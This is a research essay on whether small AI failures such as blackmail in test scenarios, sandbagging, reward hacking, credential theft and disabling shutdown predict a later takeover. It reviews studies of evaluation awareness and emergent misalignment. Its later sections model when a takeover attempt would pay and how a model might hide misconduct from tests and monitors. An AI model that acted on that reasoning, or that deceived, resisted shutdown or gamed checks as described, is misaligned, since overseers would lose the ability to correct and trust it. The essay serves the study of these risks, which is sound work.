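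Hopman and colleagues studied the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, whose prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Removing this instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The instruction doesn't mention blackmail, but it tells the model to think about its own continuation just before the model learns that someone is about to shut it down. Most of the blackmail was therefore a response to the prompt, but the change doesn't explain the remaining 18%, which is still a high rate.

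Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) describes a comparable effect in a simulated office. Gemini models sometimes distorted their summary of a budget that recommended replacing them. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights lowered the rate of distortion from 6.2% to 0.2%, which seems consistent with a wish to survive. But removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" lowered the rate further, and those phrases make the scene sound more like fiction without changing what the model stands to lose.

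There is better evidence that Gemini models treat some tests as games. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* looked at three sets of artificial scenarios in which a model could behave unethically. Gemini did so almost as often when its reasoning clearly showed it thought the situation was contrived. But it behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation. In one run, it concluded that the "solution" to the puzzle was to blackmail someone.

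These are correlations, so the model might have behaved badly for some other reason and also described the scene as a puzzle. They also don't readily explain Gemini's large share of the cases in Instrumental Choices. A search of those transcripts found only 11 in which a model clearly suspected a test, and in ten of them it did not take the shortcut. But the search couldn't cover reasoning that the developers had encrypted, so it may have missed some play-acting.

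### Varying twelve features at once

Changing one sentence in one scenario doesn't show whether the same change would matter in others. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore varied twelve features independently across 11 scenarios and 23 models, collecting more than 600,000 samples. Six features should matter to an agent that weighs consequences. They include a threat of replacement, human review of the agent's actions, and whether the forbidden act would achieve anything. The other six, which include the date, the amount of irrelevant text and various instructions about how to behave, are unrelated to the theory of instrumental convergence.

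Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, estimated the effects with a logistic regression, which can be written as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where *P* is the chance that the model does something its users would disapprove of, *b* is the starting level for that model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature *F*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Working with odds makes rare and common behaviour comparable. A feature that doubles the odds moves a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 33% to about 50%, and the regression treats the two changes as equally large.

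The two groups of features explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic group was not clearly more important in more capable models. Whether the forbidden act would work had only a small effect. This is some evidence against the idea that models choose these acts for their results, and it differs from the finding in Instrumental Choices, where models took a shortcut much less often when it was useless. The most likely reason for the difference is that an agent in a terminal can see at once whether a tool solves its problem. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their hints about whether an act would work were often subtle, so the models may have missed them.

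A goal that conflicted with the humans' goals had a larger and more consistent effect. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that misbehaviour which rises with such a conflict is more likely to indicate broader misalignment, while misbehaviour which disappears after a clarification may well come from ambiguity. This is a reasonable starting point, but one of the study's own cases shows how it can mislead. The conflict had an especially large effect on Claude 4.5 models in a scenario about buying computer chips, where failing to send an email the user had requested counted as misbehaviour. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first. That was unhelpful because the purchase was urgent, but it doesn't look like an attempt to gain control.

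Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a trap they call *circular analysis*. Suppose a team writes a scenario with a threat to the model and sees no misbehaviour. It adjusts the wording until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour falls. Removing the threat might explain the fall, but the team had tuned the scenario with the threat in place, so almost any change could have reduced the misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, the UK AISI researchers tuned their scenarios on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The same doubt applies to any striking before-and-after figure from a scenario that somebody selected because it worked, including the 86% and the 6.2% above.

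### How to design a test of motive

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, drew five rules from building more than 20 test environments:

- The behaviour should have several plausible causes, or no obvious one.
- It should be surprising, given what researchers already know about how models behave.
- The user's instructions should have one clear meaning.
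- Nothing in the setting should nudge the model towards the act, least of all by supplying both the act and an excuse for it.
- The situation should be one that could really occur.

Their fourth rule came from cases such as a file in which an earlier copy of the model warns that reporting the file will lead to retraining and tells the reader not to mention it. If the model doesn't mention the file, it may be protecting itself or just following the instruction.

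Their main example is a version of Apollo Research's maths test in which a model loses some of its abilities if it scores high. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs. In its reasoning, it often quoted a line from the prompt, "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", next to the rule that high scorers would not be deployed, and inferred that the user wanted a low score. After the researchers rewrote the material, R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's fell from 31.6% to 0%. A model that scores lower after reading about the consequences may therefore have misread them as a request, so such tests are weaker evidence that models want to keep their abilities.

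Kroiz and colleagues go too far in concluding that confusion fully explains the sandbagging in both models. Their rewrite removed the misleading line, but it also made the file longer and moved the consequences into a change log at the bottom, with a note that they had been taken out so that models wouldn't see them. A model that wanted to keep its abilities might have paid less attention to a threat presented that way. Other researchers dispute the conclusion for o3, which in similar tests has sometimes reasoned about whether an innocent excuse would survive a check. A model capable of that could also appear confused when it isn't.

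Removing one possible cause at a time can also miss causes that overlap. In *Why did my model do that?*, from the same team, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email to investors and discovered that the main client was using the company's product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical material cut this to 35%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers removed several other reasons for concern. The model's own account was unreliable, because it endorsed many motives at once and the one it cited most did not have the largest effect.

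A better method is to work out what a suspected motive predicts and check whether it happens. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an example with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to commit a small change to a program while an automatic check rejected the program's many existing errors. In 13% of runs the model got round the check against instructions, and it remarked on how much work fixing the errors would be. It cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It also never advised another developer to leave the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it honestly thought they should stay. The researchers then let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model that knew it had done wrong might choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi didn't. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence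 that it was trying to deceive anyone, but they warned that it might have recognised the test or not understood the choice.

Researchers could use the same approach on real incidents. After an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a security test, *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposed telling the model that researchers would watch it closely on the next attempt. If it then behaved better, that would suggest it knew OpenAI would object. The improvement would not reveal the model's motive, because a model cutting corners to pass a test has as much reason to avoid being seen as one seeking control.

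### Does the motive matter if the harm is the same?

The difference between a motive and a mistake might not seem to matter to whoever owns the server. If an agent disables a shutdown script, the machine keeps running whether the agent was confused or wanted to survive. A reply in the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* also argues that a model that misbehaves whenever it meets certain trigger phrases is in effect misaligned, since people will never avoid all of those phrases. On this view, the fact that a prompt caused the misbehaviour does not excuse it, because models will meet many prompts that nobody has vetted.

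The opposite view is that the motive matters because the remedy depends on it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company whose model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way past the filter, and the company would need much more expensive protection. The motive also affects what is likely to happen next. A model that misread its task should stop when someone corrects it, whereas a model that wants control has a reason to try again another way.

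Whether the motive matters depends on the decision. The owner should remove the agent's extra rights at once, without waiting to learn why it took them, and a tester who wants to know how often agents exceed their permissions should count the confused ones too. But a behavior is a precursor to power-seeking only if the two share a cause, so a count that mixes misread instructions with attempts to gain control can't by itself show whether those attempts are becoming more common. Even the simple remedies in Instrumental Choices separate the two only roughly, because an agent that wanted more resources might also hold back after a reminder if it thought the reminder meant someone was checking.

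So many alarming results have turned out to have innocent explanations that a sensible investigator now looks for one first. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model was seeking power. But a capable model that did want control would do best to act where an innocent explanation was available, for instance where its instructions really were unclear.

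## Whether small failures predict large ones

Suppose investigators have ruled out every innocent explanation in the auditor case. The agent understood its instructions, had an easy permitted way to do the job, and still made itself a permanent administrator. They have learned something about how this agent treats servers, but this is evidence about the chance of a takeover only if the small cases and the large case share a cause, which is the third premise of the argument for testing.

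One possible cause of power-seeking is instrumental reasoning. An agent might work out that more power would serve its goals, and take power only when it expected to benefit. It could then take nothing for years before taking a great deal at once. Another possible cause is a habit, left over from training, of taking more than a task needs. An agent with this habit would act on it even without a good opportunity, so the habit should show in small matters first. Small failures would therefore be a more useful warning if the cause is habit.

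### How training could teach an agent to hoard

In Alex Turner's account of intrinsic power-seeking, such a habit could form because gathering resources earns rewards across many otherwise unrelated tasks. An agent might learn to gather only what its user needs or to seek resources in general. Both tendencies lead to the same actions during training, so a developer who rewards results strengthens both.

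In Turner's example, an agent that runs experiments for a user reserves a little more computing time than they need, just in case. A careful engineer might do the same, and no single reservation looks like an attempt to gain power. The pattern would appear only in the records of many jobs, which would show that the agent always reserves too much. Turner also imagines a more dangerous version where the agent copies itself to another set of machines because its current ones might fail. Its written reasoning might be entirely about serving the user without interruption.

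Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on tasks where spare resources help and another on tasks where they don't, then comparing how much each copy requests beyond what it needs on new tasks. No published study seems to have done this. The closest real case is in Anthropic's September system card, where training exercises that accidentally rewarded guessing credentials led to related cheating outside the training set.

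Hoarding resources would not by itself show that an agent wants to take over. The agent might acquire more than it needs during a task and lose interest when the task ends, which would only be wasteful. If it instead valued having the resources afterwards, it would have a reason to protect its future chances, and so to behave well while its developers decide whether to release it. Turner's account makes the first kind of agent plausible, but needs a further argument to make the second plausible.

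### When learning to cheat spreads

The best experimental evidence for a shared cause comes from research on cheating rather than hoarding. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward for a task without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before any test can fail it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design. The Anthropic researchers first made sure that a model knew about certain cheats, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that mentioned them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on Anthropic's own coding exercises, in which the cheats worked. Finally, they gave it six tests for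 other kinds of misconduct.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises evidence that models that had learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, though nobody had trained them to do these things. If one round of training produces both kinds of behaviour, cheating on a coding exercise is a precursor in the full sense, because it shares a cause with much worse acts.

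Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and exercises are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with open models and programming problems that allowed three ways of cheating. Two of the tests directly concern power. In one, a model learns that people are about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it could blackmail someone into stopping them. In the other, an AI trading assistant learns that its role will grow if regulators catch one more human manager breaking the rules, and it could make up a violation.

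| How the model learned of the cheats | Model | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 1–2% | 18% | 4.0–4.3% |
| **Prompt** | GPT-OSS 20B | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| **Prompt** | Olmo 32B | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| **Documents** | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 4–10% | 39–65% | 10.0–12.8% |
| **Documents** | Olmo 32B (two runs) | 9–15% | 15–25% | 5.7–6.3% |

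The rows for models that learned from the prompt show only the worst runs, and even in those the misconduct varied between tests. The published figures imply that these models scored about zero on two of the six tests, and that framing a colleague made up most of the Olmo models' total. Among the models that learned from documents, Olmo 32B behaved clearly worse than a control with the cheats disabled. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its control had also drifted towards misconduct.

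Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution would fail. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case (*inoculation prompting*). The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct score ended up close to that of models that never learned to.

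That result complicates the premise that small failures predict large ones. Two models can cheat equally often on code while only one would also frame a colleague. The spread to other situations apparently depended on whether cheating meant breaking the rules or following them, so a tester who knows only how often a model cheats can't tell whether it would do worse things. The remedy isn't dependable either, since Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in their models.

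In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov report cheating without wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on more varied coding exercises and let the models discover the cheats themselves. Both did, and one cheat replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On Anthropic's six tests, both models scored about zero, apart from occasional failures on one test that Kimi had also failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misconduct by forbidding the cheating in the strongest terms while still rewarding it. The models soon went back to cheating and behaved no worse elsewhere.

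Their best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general tendency to misbehave. One exercise they kept out of training is especially relevant to hoarding, because a model could speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it was allowed. The trained model cheated more on this exercise as training went on, but mainly by working out answers before the timer started. One would expect a model inclined to hoard resources to take the extra processors instead.

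Both models did become broadly misaligned when they were instead trained to imitate examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the invented documents in the other studies affected the results, because they may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. If so, whether small misconduct spreads depends partly on what a model has read about it. The experiments show that it can spread, and that the wider misconduct can include attempts to gain influence, but not that this is usual.

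### What the theorems leave open

Formal theory might supply the general link that the experiments lack. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most possible goals, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open. In a toy version, an agent can either switch itself off or stay on and later pick one of three outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four possibilities, and switching off comes first in only six of them. Staying on is therefore better under 18 of the 24 rankings. The theorem extends this kind of counting to agents that move through many states. It measures the power an agent has in a state *s* as

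$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most the agent could collect from there onwards if each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before. *E* is an average over the rewards the agent might turn out to have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one might want.

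Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five objections to such proofs, and the newer version of the paper develops some of them further. The most vivid uses Dreamland, a thought experiment that replaces the off switch with a large set of harmless dreams that the agent can never leave. In a toy version with ten dreams and the three original outcomes, a dream comes first in 77% of rankings. By the same reasoning as the proofs, most agents would choose to sleep for ever, and developers could easily remove the danger. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike, but if so, counting outcomes is not a good way to predict what agents choose.

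Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about agents that people have deliberately trained from a result about most possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but that doesn't mean a person who helps her nearly became a murderer. Besides, an agent could prefer to keep its options open without wanting to disempower everyone else.

These are good objections to the theorem, but they don't refute Turner's account of hoarding, which depends on what training rewards rather than on a count of possible goals. Thorstad responds to such accounts that the standard examples of agents learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a game agent that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. Language models, Thorstad argues, understand too much to make such mistakes. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence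 whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give people tumours for research.

A chat answer is weak evidence on this point because it shows only that the model knew what was right. GLM-5.1 raided the budget even though it knew that the finance department had authority over it. Kutasov and colleagues blamed some of Claude's worst test results on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, the setting where a model is most likely to give the answer Thorstad received.

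As Tarsney concludes, instrumental convergence may predict little about an agent unless nearly absolute power is within its reach, because different agents want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must either veto one, which leaves the other nine equally likely, or boost one, which raises its chance to 1 in 4 and leaves the others at 1 in 12 each. Neither option is more powerful for agents in general, because the better choice depends on what the agent wants. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should use the veto to rule it out, since the boost would leave a 1 in 12 chance of it happening. An agent that likes only one outcome should use the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9.

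Safe tests offer modest choices of this sort. If instrumental reasoning is the shared cause of small and large power-seeking, an agent could turn down extra access in every test and still take control of everything once that became possible, without any change in its goals. Tarsney's argument also allows for the opposite pattern. Where many powerful actors check one another, seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, so an agent might take small advantages and never try for more. In both cases, the agent's small choices would be a poor guide to the large one.

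### Over-eager work

A simpler view is that present failures come from models trying too hard to complete the assigned task. Anthropic holds this view of its own models' attempts to get around restrictions, and the Instrumental Choices results fit it well, since models took the shortcut mainly when the official route was blocked. Such an agent steals a credential to fix a bug and stops once the bug is fixed. On this view, small failures and a takeover have different causes, because nobody assigns an agent a takeover as its task.

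AI agents are being given bigger tasks. An agent told to keep a company profitable for a year has no natural stopping point, and many of the obstacles it meets will be other people's decisions. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it could seek power simply as a means to its goal. Excessive zeal for a task could therefore lead from small failures to larger ones, including stolen credentials and disabled safeguards on important systems. It is less clear that this zeal would lead to a permanent seizure of control, which would take far more than any ordinary task requires.

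Tests of current agents best support the explanation that these failures come from over-eager work. This suggests that small failures help predict somewhat larger ones, particularly in long jobs where something goes wrong, but it gives much less reason to see them as early attempts at a takeover.

### How much a clean result is worth

Now suppose that a test finds nothing. SysAdmin gave each model 400 tasks, and after correction Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero. The highest true rate that is still compatible with no cases in 400 runs, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* that solves

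$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.75%. If people then gave the model a million similar tasks, it could misbehave in 7,500 of them without contradicting the test. To show by the same method that a rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs.

Even that is generous, because the formula treats the runs as independent. SysAdmin repeated ten jobs many times, and a model that behaves well in one run of a job will probably behave well in the next. The formula also assumes that the model would act the same way outside the test.

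#### Whether models notice tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers measure it by counting how often a model mentions the possibility unprompted, or by showing it records of conversations and asking which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results from 2025. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to pick out the tests among 1,000 records. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

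In 2026 Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer records and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89 across 12 models. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. These scores show what models can do when asked, but they may not do as much unasked. The real conversations also came from public sources, and the ratings were affected by who had written the model's side.

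Unprompted suspicion appears to be less common. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, found it in 19% of hazardous tasks that took a single response and in 6% of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures count only suspicion that models put in writing, so they may miss much of it.

Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode it guessed that the evaluators might want a refusal, then that they probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and it did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress talk of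 being tested, which made misconduct more likely in some cases. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which open models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

A model might also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them even when their reasoning doesn't mention being evaluated. A monitor that searches for such mentions would miss this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

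#### What 100 clean runs can establish

The effect on a tester's conclusions can be large. Take invented numbers. Before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is power-seeking. A power-seeking model shows the precursor in 5% of runs, and a harmless one shows it in 1%, by mistake. A power-seeking model then has a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 runs cleanly, and a harmless one has a 37% chance. After 100 clean runs, the probability that the model is power-seeking is

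$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95^{100}}{0.2 \times 0.95^{100} + 0.8 \times 0.99^{100}} \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4%. That would be a very good reason to trust the model. But suppose there is an even chance that a power-seeking model spots the tests and acts like a harmless one throughout. Its chance of a clean record is then the average of 0.6% and 37%, or about 19%, and the calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.186}{0.2 \times 0.186 + 0.8 \times 0.366} \approx 0.11$$

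The same 100 clean runs now leave an 11% chance that the model is power-seeking, and after 1,000 clean runs the figure is still 11%. If the chance that the model spots the tests fell from 50% to 10%, the figure would drop to about 3%, so a tester here should make the tests more realistic before adding runs.

The result also depends on the assumption that the model recognises either all the runs as tests or none of them. If it instead had an even chance of recognising each run separately, it would fail some of those it did not recognise, and the probability would fall to about 3%. A varied set of tests is therefore more useful than many runs of one test, because a model that recognises one test is less likely to recognise them all.

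Both calculations assume a shared cause by setting the precursor's rate at 5% for power-seeking models and 1% for harmless ones. If the two rates were equal, 100 clean runs would leave the probability that the model is power-seeking at 20%, where it started, and a failure wouldn't change it either. Nobody has measured these rates, because that would require a collection of models already known to be power-seeking.

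### Training that hides failures

When tests do find failures, developers usually train them away. Ajeya Cotra thinks this could make matters worse. *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical company that trains a model called Alex by rewarding whatever human judges approve of. When the company notices Alex trying to get round its security, the obvious response is to penalise that attempt and any similar acts it can find. Cotra expects this to reduce detectable misconduct dramatically.

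But people can only penalize acts that they discover while they still control the rewards. Alex could avoid every penalty by giving up all misconduct or only the misconduct that people might catch. A successful takeover would go unpunished, so the training gives Alex no reason to rule it out. A clean record after training therefore wouldn't show whether a model was honest or was waiting for a chance to take over. Cotra's scenario assumes that the company takes only basic precautions, and it is a prediction about far more capable systems, not an observation.

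Newer experiments support a more limited version of the worry. Models trained to write insecure code are known to begin giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard questions, but they gave malicious answers again when a prompt asked for the reply as computer code.

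Mixing the good examples in from the start did not solve the problem. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved on fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but on 22.3% of the same questions in code format. GPT-4.1 misbehaved on fewer than 2.1% of the ordinary questions and 31.2% of those in code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave harmless replies to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

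The experiments show that corrective training can remove misconduct in the situations testers look at and leave it in place elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results in the blackmail scenarios were misleading for the same reason. The models' behaviour differs from the patience that Cotra describes. A fishing trip offers no opportunity to seize power, and nothing suggests that the models were waiting for one. The researchers also only added good examples and did not penalise the bad behaviour.

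Questioning a model about its views may not expose the problem. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this idea and kept to it in debate. This training should have protected the model when it later learned to cheat, as inoculation prompting does. But its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of cheating models that had never seen the documents.

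Failures are still worth correcting, but developers have good reason to keep some tests out of training altogether, and to check a corrected model both in ordinary situations and in ones that resemble the original failure. A lower failure rate on the tests that guided the correction is weak evidence that the model will behave better elsewhere.

### Whether there should be more signs by now

Some critics think the rarity of small failures is evidence against the theory. Current models can state that they are AI systems running on computers that people can switch off. Under some older versions of the theory, an agent that understood this should by default start working out how to avoid being switched off. Yet SysAdmin confirmed misconduct in only 1.4% of tasks, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in the shutdown experiments. The critics complain that believers count each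 alarming result as confirmation, then respond to any ordinary explanation by saying the theory was only ever about much more capable systems.

The complaint is partly fair. If finding small failures would make the theory more likely, then looking carefully and not finding them must make it less likely. Anyone who took the first shutdown results as confirmation should have lost some confidence after the later ones.

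How much confidence is justified depends on the version of the theory. Turner's version does predict visible signs, and in a 2024 post he expected them in systems built within three years. He predicted that agents would seek power outside the situations they had trained on, though not as part of any larger plan. Many of the incidents in Anthropic's system cards fit that description, but models that were just over-eager to finish their tasks would cause the same incidents. Only Turner's explanation predicts that an agent will also take things that are useless to its task. Instrumental Choices found that models took the shortcut much less often when it achieved nothing, which counts against a strong habit of taking power for its own sake, at least in those ten models.

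Defenders of the instrumental version have a better reply. In Carlsmith's inequality, *p* is close to zero for a weak system, and a model that understood its situation well enough to want to avoid shutdown would presumably know that its chances were poor. The reply is sound, but if this version of the theory predicts no attempts from current models, the attempts people do observe can't support it. Its defenders then have to rely on the argument instead of on blackmail and shutdown experiments.

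Another reply is that models recognise the tests. In the invented example, if a power-seeking model has an even chance of recognising them, clean results still cut the probability of power-seeking from 20% to 11%. Dismissing clean results completely would mean being certain that a power-seeking model would spot every test, and the measurements of evaluation awareness don't support that.

Someone could also accept that failures are rare but deny that the rate matters much. Many people doubt that an AI system would ever blackmail someone or disable its own off switch, and one believable case is enough to answer them, while further cases add less. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments as proof that such behaviour is possible, but estimating how likely a takeover is requires knowing the failure rate and its cause.

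## Why the large failure might come without warning

If Cotra's Alex behaved well only until it could take over, that would be a treacherous turn, an idea older than her scenario. People would see good behaviour until the takeover, so the fourth premise of the argument for testing, that the large case may give no usable warning, would be true.

### Bostrom's story

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains the idea with a story. Companies and armies put AI into cars, factories and drones. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the software's poor judgement. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. By the time some researchers come close to building a much more general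 AI, the pessimists have been wrong for years and large industries depend on further progress. The researchers test their AI in a sealed environment. It behaves well there, and better as they make it more intelligent, but it turns on them after they let it out.

The people in this story have plenty of real evidence. But all of it comes from systems too weak to win a conflict, and a weak system does best by cooperating, whatever its goals are.

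Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its makers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose so that the engineers would wrongly think they had learned something and trust its successor more. Another AI might go years without deceiving anyone. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first the only way to do that is to give good answers and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A test of its motives in the early years would not have found a plan to do this, because the AI had not yet formed one.

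Experimenters have had little success in getting a treacherous turn to arise on its own. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden faults in AI, describes an attempt with simple agents that learned by trial and error. The evaluation team set up the rewards so that a treacherous turn would earn more, with part of the environment standing in for a human observer. No agent learned to make one, though the team could easily produce similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or giving the agents examples to imitate.

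This is weak evidence against the idea. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had already argued that an AI was unlikely to discover by exploration that its developers would one day stop being able to modify it. The AI would have to work this out by abstract reasoning, or suspect it from the start, and the TrojAI agents were probably too simple to do either.

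### When an attempt would pay

According to the same 2019 paper, this kind of patience makes sense only if the AI expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because the AI can stop it. Otherwise its goals will change before it can benefit from waiting. This belief need not be true, so a system that wrongly thinks its chance has come would turn too early.

Carlsmith's inequality shows what counts as a chance. Rearranged, it says that an AI should act when its chance of success *p* satisfies

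$$p > \frac{N-F}{S-F}$$

where *S*, *F* and *N* are again the values of succeeding, failing and carrying on as before. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60. The AI acts only if its chance of success is above 60%. Now suppose that each new version of the system has a chance five percentage points higher than the last, starting at 30%. The first seven versions, up to 60%, all cooperate, and the eighth attempts a takeover. Its abilities have risen steadily and its goals have not changed at all, but its behaviour changes completely between one version and the next. Anyone who had counted incidents would have recorded zero seven times, with nothing to show that the seventh zero was more worrying than the first.

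The threshold depends heavily on these numbers. If failure were worth −100, because the AI especially dreaded what would follow, the AI would need a chance of success above 80%. If instead cooperation were worth only 20, because its developers planned to retrain it, a chance above 20% would be enough.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows where a value for cooperation might come from. In this model, the AI earns a reward *r* at every step while it runs, and values each step at *γ* times the one before. While people remain in control, there is a chance *d* at each step that they will shut it down for good. A takeover costs *C* once and removes that danger. The two values are

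$$N = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-d)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C$$

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 steps' reward, and a takeover is worth 99 minus its cost, *C*. Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. If attempts can fail, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and *C* is small enough to ignore, the AI needs about a 51% chance of success to prefer a takeover. Raising the chance of shutdown to 5% per step lowers this threshold to 17%. So an AI that is more likely to be shut down would accept worse odds, and more of its attempts would fail.

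The threshold alone therefore doesn't imply that the first attempt will succeed. An AI that acts when its chance of success is 61% will fail 39% of the time, and a failed takeover would give any survivors a very clear warning. For the first attempt to be nearly certain of success, the AI must either gain a lot of ability at once or wait for better odds than the threshold requires.

Waiting can be sensible for an AI that seeks power. Suppose an attempt to gain power has a 65% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a year. The AI does better to wait. But if there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it during the year with a system that doesn't share its goals, waiting gives it only a 63% chance (0.7 × 90%). It should then act now, and there is a 35% chance that people will see it fail.

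### Misjudging the odds

The argument so far assumes that the AI knows its chances of success exactly. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by Carlsmith, makes the milder assumption that an AI attempting a takeover chooses rationally and is at least decently calibrated. Real systems may not be even decently calibrated.

Suppose the AI's true chance is 40%, well below its threshold of 60%, but its estimates vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that it wrongly puts its odds above 60% is

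$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{60-40}{15}\right) \approx 0.09$$

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. About one such system in eleven would attempt a takeover too early, and six in ten of those attempts would fail. A system that knew how unreliable its estimates were could protect itself by demanding a higher figure. If it acted only on an estimate above 80%, the chance of a premature attempt would fall to 0.4%.

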